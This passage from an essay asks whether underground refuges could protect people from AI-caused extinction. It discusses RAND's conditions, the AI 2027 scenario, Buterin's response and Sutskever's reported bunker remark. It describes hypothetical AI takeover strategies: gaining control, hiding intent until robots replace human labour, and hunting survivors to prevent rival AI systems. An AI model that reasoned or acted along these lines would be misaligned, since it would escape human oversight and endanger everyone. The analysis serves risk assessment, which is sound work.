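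The Existential Risk Observatory disputes the study's approach in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argues that a superhuman AI need not limit itself to three methods, and that conquerors rarely have to kill most of their opponents. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

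This would be bad for refuges, because the AI could then order or pay people to look for them. Those people might include the builders and former residents. RAND's conditions are more reassuring about an AI that has not yet gained control, since it would have to prepare its attack while people could still stop it.

### An AI that still needs people

The third condition matters most for a refuge. Today people run the power stations, mines and chip factories that AI depends on. According to the RAND study, if an AI killed most of them too early, this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down and the AI would stop working. A refuge would then only have to survive the first attack and stay hidden until the power failed, which even a site with a year's food might manage.

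A capable AI would presumably foresee this problem and wait to attack until it no longer needed people. In *AI 2027*, the AI waits until robots can run the economy, and then waits longer to make sure it will succeed. Its dependence on people therefore gives humanity more time to prevent an attack, but little protection once one begins.

It is hard to say how much time is left. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things. But Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

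Waiting would also deprive people of any warning. In the scenario, most people think researchers have solved the problem of keeping AI safe, so nobody has a reason to seal a refuge. The expert quoted by Imagining the Digital Future thinks humanity could also lose power and die out gradually. In that case, there might never be an obvious time to seal one.

### Whether hunting survivors would be worthwhile

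An AI might ignore a few hundred people underground, who would use few resources and have no weapons that could hurt it. But people who had built one AI might build another, and Turchin expects a hostile AI to prevent rivals from appearing. By this reasoning, engineers with a reactor and a room full of computers would be in more danger than the hunters and subsistence farmers Hanson wanted in a refuge. A low-tech refuge would also leave fewer purchases to trace and give off less heat.

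This is a weak defence, though, because an AI with millions of robots could search for the refuge with very little effort, and even a small chance of a future rival might be reason enough to do so. If the AI left the refuge alone but used up the land above it, the residents would still die when their supplies ran out.

### Refuges as a way to buy time

A refuge could also be useful if it kept people alive until something else stopped the AI, such as a technical fault, a rival system or people who had regained control. If the danger ends at a rate of r per year and the AI finds a given refuge at a rate of p per year, the chance that the refuge lasts long enough is about

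r / (r + p)

With r at 5 per cent and p at 20 per cent, one refuge would have a one in five chance of lasting, and there would be roughly an even chance that at least one of ten independent refuges lasted. But if r were only 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one of the ten lasted would be about 1.5 per cent.

The value of a delay therefore depends on how likely rescue is. In *AI 2027* there is almost no chance of rescue, because people lose their last plausible chance to control the AI at the end of 2027, two and a half years before the attack.

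Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the scenario is too one-sided. He argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the biological attack would be much less certain to succeed if the defenders also had powerful AI. Refuges would be more useful in such a contest, since they could protect people during the first attack while others fought back. The people inside would probably not be the only survivors.

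### When people use AI as a weapon

Axios describes two broad routes to catastrophe, in which people either lose control of AI or use it as a weapon. In the second case, a small group might use AI to design a deadly microbe. The microbe would not seek out survivors, and the group would probably have no army of drones to hunt for them, so a staffed refuge would be as useful as in any other engineered pandemic.

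According to the Existential Risk Observatory, the RAND study describes an attack with a new pathogen by various human actors as plausible. If AI makes such attacks more likely, it strengthens the case for refuges. In the earlier calculation, doubling the yearly chance of an extinction-level pandemic would halve the weight a future life needs for refuges to break even, from about 0.7 to 0.36 per cent. The same AI might also help develop vaccines and detect outbreaks, which would reduce the need for refuges.

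### Ilya Sutskever's bunker

At least one prominent AI scientist has talked about building a bunker. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao describes a meeting in the summer of 2023 between Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and new researchers at the company. According to an extract in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, Sutskever began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", and a puzzled researcher interrupted him. Sutskever replied, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can think and reason roughly as well as people). He added that going into it would be optional.

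Hao's account of the exchange comes from a researcher who was there. Two other people told her that Sutskever often mentioned a bunker. *Fortune* asked Sutskever and OpenAI for comment outside normal hours, and neither responded (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025, *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*).

The remark is good evidence that Sutskever thought AGI could put its makers in danger, but the danger he described came from other people, because he expected governments everywhere to want the technology. A bunker for a company's core scientists would have more in common with the Greenbrier than with a refuge. He didn't claim it would keep out a hostile AI, and neither account reports that OpenAI built it.
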